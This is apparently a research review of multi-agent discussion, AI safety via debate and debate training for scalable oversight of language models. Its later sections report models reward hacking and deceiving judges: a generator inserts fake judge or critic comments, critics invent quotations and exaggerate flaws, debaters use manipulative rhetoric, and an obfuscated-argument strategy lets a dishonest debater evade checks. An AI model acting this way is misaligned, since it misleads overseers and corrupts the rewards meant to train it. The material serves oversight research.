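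The model's most questionable assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Discussion is supposed to work because sound arguments persuade more than faulty ones, so if right answers came with better arguments, belief in them would tend to rise. Choi and colleagues tested this by tracking the agents' average individual accuracy, which stayed roughly level from round to round. This suggests the arguments of these small models did little to move agents towards the right answer.

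The theorem's other assumptions can fail too. An agent's accuracy should rise when the agents around it are more accurate and fall when they are weaker. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that models also react to the order in which they read messages, and that they may improve an answer just by thinking about it again. The theorem also can't account for Qwen's arithmetic results, in which the group's accuracy fell to 67%. Imitation alone should not have pulled it much below the 81.4% that single answers scored.

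### When following the group helps

Another simple model allows discussion to help or to hurt. Let p be the share of agents that are right before a round. In the round, each wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and each right agent becomes wrong with probability b. The share that is right then changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is zero when p = a/(a + b). Below that threshold discussion raises the agents' accuracy, and above it discussion lowers it.

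If a is 0.15 and b is 0.05, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% accuracy gain 6 points from corrections and lose 3 from being misled, so they end the round at 63%. Agents that start at 90% gain only 1.5 points, because few of them are wrong, and lose 4.5, so they end at 87%. Discussion lowers this second group's accuracy even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be misled. In later rounds, both groups move closer to 75%.

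Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's proof of this result unrealistically assumes that a and b stay the same however many of an agent's peers are right. Measuring a and b also takes care, because an agent would change some of its answers even if it answered the question again without reading anything. Discussion can also raise each agent's accuracy but still do worse than a vote. For example, five independent agents that are each 60% accurate score 68.3% with a vote, more than the 63% that each reaches after a round of discussion.

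There is some evidence for the general pattern. Across 62 test sets, Zhu and colleagues found that discussion tended to help more where the model was less accurate. Wynn and colleagues found that discussion always lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. On the same test, Choi and colleagues found that two rounds of discussion were more accurate than the vote with Qwen (85.7% against 83.0%) but less accurate with Llama (72.7% against 78.0%).

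### A test at equal token cost

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, mentioned earlier, five copies of the model also discussed 250 questions from MMLU-Pro over three rounds. The discussion used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 independent samples would use.

Discussion scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1% and used 13,982 tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 in favour of discussion, so the two may be equally good, but discussion is unlikely to have a large advantage on this task. Stopping the discussion after the first round and counting the votes would have saved 78% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points.

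In another condition, the program replaced every message from a peer with one about a different question, cut or repeated to match the original's length. The agents still scored 55.0%. With only 250 questions, the difference of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance, so we can't tell whether the content of the messages helped.

Discussion also made the agents' agreement a much worse guide to whether they were right. After the discussion, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. If five agents independently told the joinery firm's bookkeeper that entry 590, the work on the workshop roof, was correct, the bookkeeper would have some reason to trust them. Their agreement would be weaker evidence after a discussion, because some of them may only have followed the others.

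This result comes from one small model on one test. With the larger Llama model that Wunderlich and colleagues tested, discussion had a slight lead that could be due to chance.

### Groups of different models

Copies of one model tend to share their errors, so an obvious remedy is to mix models. *CortexDebate* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. In each round, an agent reads only the peers that score above average for their estimated usefulness to it. The program calculates these scores before the round from each peer's size and training data, its stated confidence, and how much its text differs from the agent's own. It also gives less weight to peers that have taken little part so far.

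On MMLU-Pro, a vote among the five models scored 46.0%, ordinary discussion 47.3% and the selective method 59.3%. Over all eight tests, the averages were 58.2%, 60.5% and 69.4%. The selective method's gains are among the largest reported for discussion over a vote. Mixing the models can't explain most of them, because ordinary discussion among the same five models gained only about two points.

However, the vote was a weak baseline. It used one answer from each model, while the discussion could run for five rounds. It also counted every model equally, while the selective method favoured models that were likely to be strong. A vote that gave those models more weight, with several samples from each, would have been a fairer comparison. The main results come from 100 questions per test, although Sun and colleagues report similar results on larger samples from four of the tests.

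In a small trial by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, combining Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5-7B made the agents' errors clearly less correlated but improved the vote by only 0.3 points. Choi and colleagues got mixed results when they assigned different roles to copies of one model. A group that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% on medical questions after discussion and 82.4% with a vote. On word problems, a group that included a "mathematician" and a "lawyer" scored 80.3% after discussion and 93.7% with a vote.

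### Confidence and different starting answers

People in a discussion can usually tell how sure the others are. In the theoretical model, if agents gave right answers more confidently and those answers therefore counted for more, belief in them would tend to rise. In the earlier example with weights of 6 and 4, suppose three of the five answers are right, and each right answer counts as 1.2 votes and each wrong one as 1. The agent's belief in the right answer then rises from 60% to 61.5% instead of staying level.

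Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to report confidence more accurately. Each agent gives a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer. The training rewards high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones. It also rewards agents for answering correctly after they read the others' scores.

The other change gives the discussion more varied starting answers. The program samples ten answers and chooses five that differ as much as possible. Five random answers from Qwen contained only 1.45 distinct answers on average, so the agents often had nothing to discuss. The selection raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

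The table averages the eight scores that the paper gives for each model:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary discussion, 5 rounds | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Discussion from varied answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Discussion with trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Discussion with both | 75.1% | 70.6% |

Part of the gain comes from training rather than confidence scores. Agents that started from varied answers and were trained only to choose the best one averaged 73.1% with Qwen and 69.3% with Llama, so confidence scores added about 2.0 and 1.3 points respectively. The benefit carried over to GPQA, a set of hard science questions not covered in training, where Llama scored 35.2% with confidence scores and 29.0% with a vote.

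The gain from varied answers alone is only about a point, and it took ten samples, compared with five for the vote. Diversity was also only weakly correlated with whether an ordinary discussion improved on its starting point (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). With over 26,000 discussions, these correlations are statistically significant but too small to be much use in predicting which discussions will help.

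### Passing on only some of the messages

When most agents give the same answer, each agent reads the same argument several times, which adds little information and may push dissenters to adopt the majority answer. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added a filter agent to select the responses that disagree most with one another and with the majority, and the program forwards them unchanged. Each agent also receives the previous round's vote and a measure of how much probability each peer's model assigned to its own answer.

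The method had the best average over six tests with all four models:

| Model | Vote | Ordinary discussion | Filtered discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

The extra information alone doesn't explain the improvement. With Llama, ordinary discussion averaged 69.4% when the probabilities were added and 68.1% when the previous vote was added. The lead over a simple vote was largest for the weakest model and only 1.1 points for Falcon, the most accurate of the four. The comparison covers only accuracy. Filtered discussion takes less computation than ordinary discussion, but the agents still answer several times and the filter requires an extra call, so a larger vote might reduce the lead.

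Choi and colleagues tried the opposite approach of protecting the majority. In one version, an agent whose answer matched the previous round's majority kept that answer. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, slightly below the 76.9% it got from a vote with no discussion. They also tested an ideal version in which agents never abandoned a right answer. It reached 82.9% after five rounds, but it requires already knowing the answers. So agents find right answers during discussion but have no dependable way to recognise and keep them.

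### Discussing only the doubtful questions

A plan that uses less computation is to take a vote first and start a discussion only if the votes disagree. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested this on 300 questions that each require several linked facts. It compared a vote among three samples with a discussion in which two agents criticised each other's answers before a moderator gave the final one. Both methods could generate at most 960 tokens per question, but the discussion used far more of that limit than the vote did.

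Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with discussion, while Ministral 3 8B scored 49.0% with the vote and 47.0% with discussion. The best simple rule, starting a discussion only when all three samples gave different answers, scored 45.0% for Llama and 50.7% for Ministral. These scores are 1.3 and 1.7 points higher than each model's better method used on every question, but neither gain was statistically significant. Picking the right method for each individual question would have given 56.0% and 58.0%, so the rule achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain.

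Discussion did little harm when the three samples all differed. With Llama, it changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 2 of 74 such questions and corrected a wrong one on 16. A vote among three different answers has no majority and is usually wrong, so there were few right answers for discussion to change.

But many of the questions on which discussion would have helped showed little or no disagreement. Discussion corrected Llama's vote on 47 questions, and on 31 of them (66%) at least two of the three samples had agreed on the wrong answer. The paper's summary describes all 31 votes as unanimous, but its breakdown shows that 17 were unanimous and 14 were split two to one. A rule that starts a discussion only when samples disagree would miss the 17 unanimous ones. Discussing every unanimous question would not have helped either, because discussion corrected 17 of Llama's answers there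 and spoiled 18.

### Answers that a program can't count

Agents can't settle a summary or an audit report by a simple vote, so discussion might help more there. Choi and colleagues had Qwen agents summarise 30 news articles and scored the best agent's summaries by how many words they shared with human-written ones. The score was 27.6 without discussion and 28.3 after three rounds. A second measure, based on longer matching sequences, fell from 18.7 to 18.5.

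Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a different baseline for such tasks, in which several agents write independent drafts and one further call writes the final version from all of them. If the joinery firm wanted a single error report from several agents, this method would combine their findings without asking any agent to answer twice.

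## Does making agents argue opposite sides help a judge find the truth?

Debate has helped judges most in experiments where the debaters could show them evidence they had not seen. When the judge can already see everything, the benefit is smaller and less reliable, and some model judges do worse after a debate than before it. The theory has improved since 2018, but it still assumes that the judge answers small questions correctly.

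### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which the agents choose their own answers and a human judge rules for whichever agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. They planned to train agents on the judge's rulings by having them debate copies of themselves, as programs had learned to play Go.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an agent that lies to the judge will usually lose to a capable opponent, and training should favour honesty. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test for each kind of question.

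Debate could also let people rule on work they could never check alone. Suppose that one debater, Alice, gives the correct total of the joinery firm's 1,200 ledger entries, and the other, Bob, disagrees. Alice must also give a total for each half of the ledger. If her overall total were wrong, at least one of the halves would be wrong too, so Bob has to say which. Alice splits that half again, and after 11 rounds only one entry is left. To settle the dispute, the firm's bookkeeper only has to add a few pairs of numbers, to check that Alice's totals are consistent, and compare the last entry with its invoice. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in a range far too large for the judge to search.

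They state the general result in terms of complexity theory. Let H be a judge with limited time, who reads a claim q and the debaters' statements and outputs true or false. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob can answer with any y, then Alice can win when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that at least one possible statement survives every possible reply. With enough further rounds, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a finished solution is limited to the class NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller.

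"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea in one experiment, with a judge program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debater arguing for a wrong digit had to name it in advance. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4%, because that debater could switch to a different wrong digit during the game.

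### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The first clear success with language came from debates between people. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, to argue over questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Software confirmed that each quotation was genuine.

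The comparison was with consultancy, in which a single agent argues unopposed for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. A coin toss decides whether the consultant defends the right answer or the wrong one. In the joinery firm's case, one agent would try to convince the bookkeeper that entry 590, for work on the workshop roof, was wrong, and the bookkeeper would know that the agent might have been told to say so.

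Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough for a difference to appear.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues did get the effect with model debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the same kind of story. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one.

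| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The judge's accuracy rose when debaters were made more persuasive, because this helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but fell when consultants were made more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence for the 2018 claim, but it depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

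### When nothing is hidden

Letting only the debaters read a text is a convenient substitute for making them more capable than the judge, but it may be a poor one. The debaters might help only by finding the right passage, which would be little evidence that a judge can follow an argument beyond its own ability. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic, science and other subjects where the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

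Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time by design. Debate also beat a more demanding baseline, the judge answering alone, when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. On the other tasks, it had little or no advantage over the judge alone.

Kenton and colleagues also let the agents choose which answer to argue for. A consultant was equally convincing whether it chose the right or the wrong answer. Compared with consultancy, debate made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. So even where debate doesn't raise accuracy much, it may be less likely than consultancy to reinforce a model's mistakes.

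### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. Both argue their positions for two rounds, and then a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution alone. This is a fairer form of consultancy, because the proposer doesn't have to defend an answer it considers wrong.

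The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The results are in macro-F1, which averages the judge's scores for identifying right solutions and for identifying wrong ones. The large Qwen proposer was right about 74% of the time, so a judge that approved everything would be about 74% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 42%.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Judge's errors with no arguments | Critic's errors | Debate's gain over consultancy | Right verdicts that the judge had checked: consultancy, debate |
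|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7% | 10.7% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 9.1% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 21.9% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7% | 20.3% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1% | 23.7% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

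Only the first three differences are statistically significant. A simpler prompt for the judge improved its results in consultancy, which halved the first gain to 7.3 points. Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of all cases in which the judge approved a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairings.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just summarising it. Models found it easier to check an answer than to produce one in all five pairings, whether or not debate helped, so that alone isn't enough.

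Two of the transcripts show the difference. In one, the Qwen3.5-35B judge had approved a faulty program after running through the examples in the question. The critic then argued that the program accepted totals below the possible minimum. The judge worked out that minimum itself, tried a new input and found the fault. In the other, a gpt-oss critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong answer when its input was zero. The judge replied that the program handled zero separately, although it had no code for this, and approved it with 99% confidence.

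Both conditions are tentative because they rest on only five pairings. Both were met in three pairings and neither in the other two, so we can't tell whether either would be enough alone. One model reviewed the transcripts to produce the checking rates, and no human checked its labels. A further test supports the first condition. When Qwen3.5-122B served as judge as well as debater, its decisions without a critic were already better, and debate's gain fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points.

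Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Judges who read only the solution and that statement gave the same verdict as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases, and neither version was clearly more accurate. On the puzzles, the short version cost $0.76 per task instead of $1.55 with Claude, and $0.13 instead of $0.49 with Gemini. Adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference to the larger Qwen pairing and made the smaller one worse.

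In the successful pairings, the judge also ended up about as accurate as the critic. With the large Qwen models, for example, the judge was wrong in 12.1% of cases after a debate and the critic in 10.7%. Simply accepting the critic's opinion would have worked about as well. The reason to have a judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but no critic in these experiments was trying to mislead.

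### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change the mind of a judge who starts with a mistaken belief. The 507 participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had to defend a different statement, and chose again.

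Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a consultant instead. The debate group's rise is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence for debate than that suggests. With about 92 people in the group, a score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group, and the gap between their final scores could be due to chance.

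The models' results were mixed:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models already had the relevant knowledge, so debate could add little, and the debater defending the false statement could persuade them to abandon a right answer. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

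Carro and colleagues suggest debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This fits the earlier results with hidden texts, but people and models differ in many other ways. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues found that combining human judges' votes added little to their accuracy. When they grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest human score in the study. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Individual judges in the same data averaged about 61% after a debate. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy either (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it).

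Carro and colleagues tested panels of model judges, instructing some judges to start with a true general belief about the topic and others with a false one. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When the copies had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even without that requirement, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%), and judges with the right answer changed their answers more often than judges with the wrong one.

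Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. Larger panels were not reliably better than panels of three.

### What sways a judge besides the evidence

Elasky and colleagues list three biases of model judges from earlier research. A judge may favour an answer because of its position in the text, because it is longer, or because the judge's own model wrote it. Khan and colleagues found that position and length strongly affected their judges. They had every debate judged twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. A judge that always prefers the first speaker then gets one of the two rulings right, so neither side gains an advantage, but the judge is right only half the time. They also capped each transcript at 900 words so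 that a debater could not win by writing more.

Human judges have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side tried to manipulate the reader with fallacies, needless jargon, extra length, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. This side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

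The manipulation moved verdicts an average of 8.6 points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which of the four styles worked. Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The selection is still reasonable here, because a debater trained to win would also keep the tactics that worked.

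People who correctly identified the manipulative side were less likely to believe it (48% against 63%), but only 30% identified it. Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63% against 41%), though some of this difference may come from the stories themselves. There were only four, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the two in which it spoke first may have been easier.

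### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

In the ledger debate, Bob could always name the wrong half because Bob knew the correct totals. When the honest debater lacks that knowledge, a dishonest debater can produce a long argument that must contain a mistake somewhere, but neither side can find it. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020.

For example, suppose Alice argues that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but the judge doesn't understand the test. The test also doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long on today's computers. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one, so he has a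 one-in-ten chance of guessing right. Alice then divides the range he picks into ten more, and after five rounds the chance that Bob has picked the false claim every time is one in 100,000.

An honest debater can truthfully say that an argument contains a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge learns nothing from that claim. Lying is easier here than refuting the lie, even though the two debaters are equally capable.

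An early response was to limit how much work the honest side has to do. Under the 2018 theory, it could need an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. These protocols work for a limited class of problems.

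In 2025 the same three researchers extended the approach with prover–estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, judges how likely each is to be true and doesn't have to find a false one. The protocol assumes that the problem has a stable breakdown, in which tiny errors in the parts don't change the conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in its guarantee. Every dishonest strategy has a reply that beats it, but the right reply may depend on that strategy in a complicated way, which makes it harder to train for. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of questions.

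### Penalising fragile arguments

Li and colleagues' own protocol, from October 2026, covers the same class of problems and removes both weaknesses. Alice breaks a claim into sub-claims. Bob then either picks one for the next round or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses. At the end, a person judges the last sub-claim directly.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is in fact false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and will find a false sub-claim at least a quarter of the time, without knowing where the errors are. If Alice had said only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result and Bob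 might have to check all 50, so the protocol does not allow such a fragile argument.

The general measure of fragility is a number ρ, called fractional block sensitivity, which is about 4 when Alice names 66 papers. Bob can calculate it, along with the best probabilities for choosing among the sub-claims. If the debate goes down d levels and Alice's conclusion is false, Bob catches the error with probability at least

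1 / ρᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob has a one in 64 chance of catching the error in each repetition. About 290 repetitions would give him a 99% chance of catching it at least once, while checking every claim at the lowest level would take 99³, or about 970,000, checks.

Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such problems if it can use human judgment only by asking for it, because the number of times it must ask grows in proportion to ρᵈ.

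The guarantee applies only to claims that have a sturdy argument. Alice's argument about the 600-digit number would lose at once, because one false sub-claim out of ten is enough to overturn it. But an honest debater who used the same argument for a number that really was prime would also lose and have to find a different proof.

The mathematics also treats the judge's answer to each small question as the truth. If the judge has a systematic bias of the kind Liu and colleagues found, the protocol cannot correct it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and others showing that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

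## What changes when the agents are trained to compete or to cooperate?

Training can make an agent pursue a goal that a prompt only describes. In the most detailed experiment so far, adding a trained critic stopped another model from learning to fool its judge, but the critic then learned tricks of its own. Lead agents trained to delegate have made broad searches faster and somewhat more accurate, although the published comparisons don't control for the total amount of work.

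### A role in a prompt and a role with a reward

Most of the agents described so far were already trained and were given a role in their prompt. Suppose the joinery firm instructs a model to argue that entry 590, the work on the workshop roof, is wrong. The model may argue well, argue badly or concede, but none of these outcomes will change the model itself.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the critic were rewarded whenever the bookkeeper ruled against an entry, it would get no reward for conceding and would learn to concede less often, even if the prompt asked for honesty.

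The reward only approximates what the designers want, so a model can learn to raise its reward without doing the task as intended. This is called reward hacking. The risk is greater when no program can check the work, as with an audit report, and another language model has to provide the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). If that model tends to approve long reports, for example, training will produce longer reports whether or not they are better.

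### Training with a critic at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent could prevent this. Their main experiment works as follows:

1. A generator writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. Its private reasoning stays hidden from the other models.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
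3. A weaker judge, whose weights never change, reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. The program asks it eight times.
4. The generator's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The generator and the critic are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts, and training in either role updates the same weights. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about 67% of the problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

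The baseline had no critic, and the judge read only the solution. A third version based the reward on the true answers instead of a judge, which gives a rough upper limit for the other two. Otherwise, the researchers used the true answers only to measure results.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
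| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers. The two-point lead is small and rests on four training runs with a critic and three without. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

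Accuracy after the peak matters more. A company that trains a model to write audit reports has no true answers to measure accuracy against, so it would see only a rising reward and couldn't tell when to stop training. A method that stays near its peak accuracy is therefore more useful than its two-point lead suggests.

Kenton and colleagues also measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts always match the truth and 0 if they are unrelated to it. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline but stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

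The transcripts show that the baseline generator learned to fool the judge by adding comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator that trained against a critic didn't develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

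Tricks like these may be easier to learn than mathematics. When a further experiment used only a fifth of the training problems, what was learned from true answers carried over much less well to new problems, while learning to convince the judge was less affected. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

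### The critic learns tricks too

In early runs, critiques had no length limit. Because the judge favoured long arguments, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. According to a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton with the same title as the paper, the generator's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

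Because of the limit, a judge may not recognise errors that take more than 150 words to explain. But Kenton and colleagues expect that, without a rule of this kind, debate training with current models will usually teach the critic to exploit the judge.

Even with the limit, training did not make the critic honest. Its usual prompt was to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that changed the answer. Another prompt was to present the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way. They often conceded early in training but rarely later. They found real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In some critiques, they used bold type and capital letters to insist on a "catastrophic" flaw.

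Training also overrode the generator's prompt. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but rose to about the same peak as before. However, a prompt induces only mild misbehaviour, and a model that had learned to mislead in earlier training might be harder to correct.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider a dishonest critic acceptable in principle, because only the generator's first answer is used after training and the critic matters only for its effect on that answer. They are more concerned that the rules needed to restrain the critic may also block useful criticism.

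The critic behaved worse with a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the generator reply to the critique made this weaker judge more reliable and raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

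The judge may also limit how much a critic can help, since a critic could recognise an error and still fail to persuade the judge. In a separate test, the researchers trained a critic on the true answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for classifying them, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

### Why other experiments gave different results

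Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others. In that experiment, training also made the generator more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh language whether or not they were wrong. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the generator could no longer reply.

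A generator can improve while the judge gets worse, because training compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose harsh critiques lower the judge's approval rate to 20% for correct solutions and 10% for wrong ones. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive a higher average reward than wrong ones, so training continues to favour them. The generator stops improving only when the judge approves correct and wrong solutions at the same rate.

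Wells and others used easier problems, nearly all of which their model could solve at the start, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues consider this the main difference between the experiments. The tight limit that Kenton and colleagues put on critiques probably also helped, since they saw the judge fooled in a similar way without it.

Gould and others at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different conclusion about the critic in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They didn't train any models. For each question they generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, had a judge score every pair, and calculated what would happen if each side always submitted the best of several random samples. If the program ranks N solutions from worst to best by the judge's score, the one in position k wins a best-of-n draw with probability

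(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the winner comes from the judge's top ten about 89% of the time. This selection imitates some of the pressure that training would put on a model to produce solutions the judge rates highly.

On programming questions, selecting solutions solely for the judge's approval raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique largely prevented this. Choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference, so an ordinary prompted critic seemed to be enough. A reply from the generator helped on programming questions and visual puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. The main results cover only 28 questions, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from better critics.

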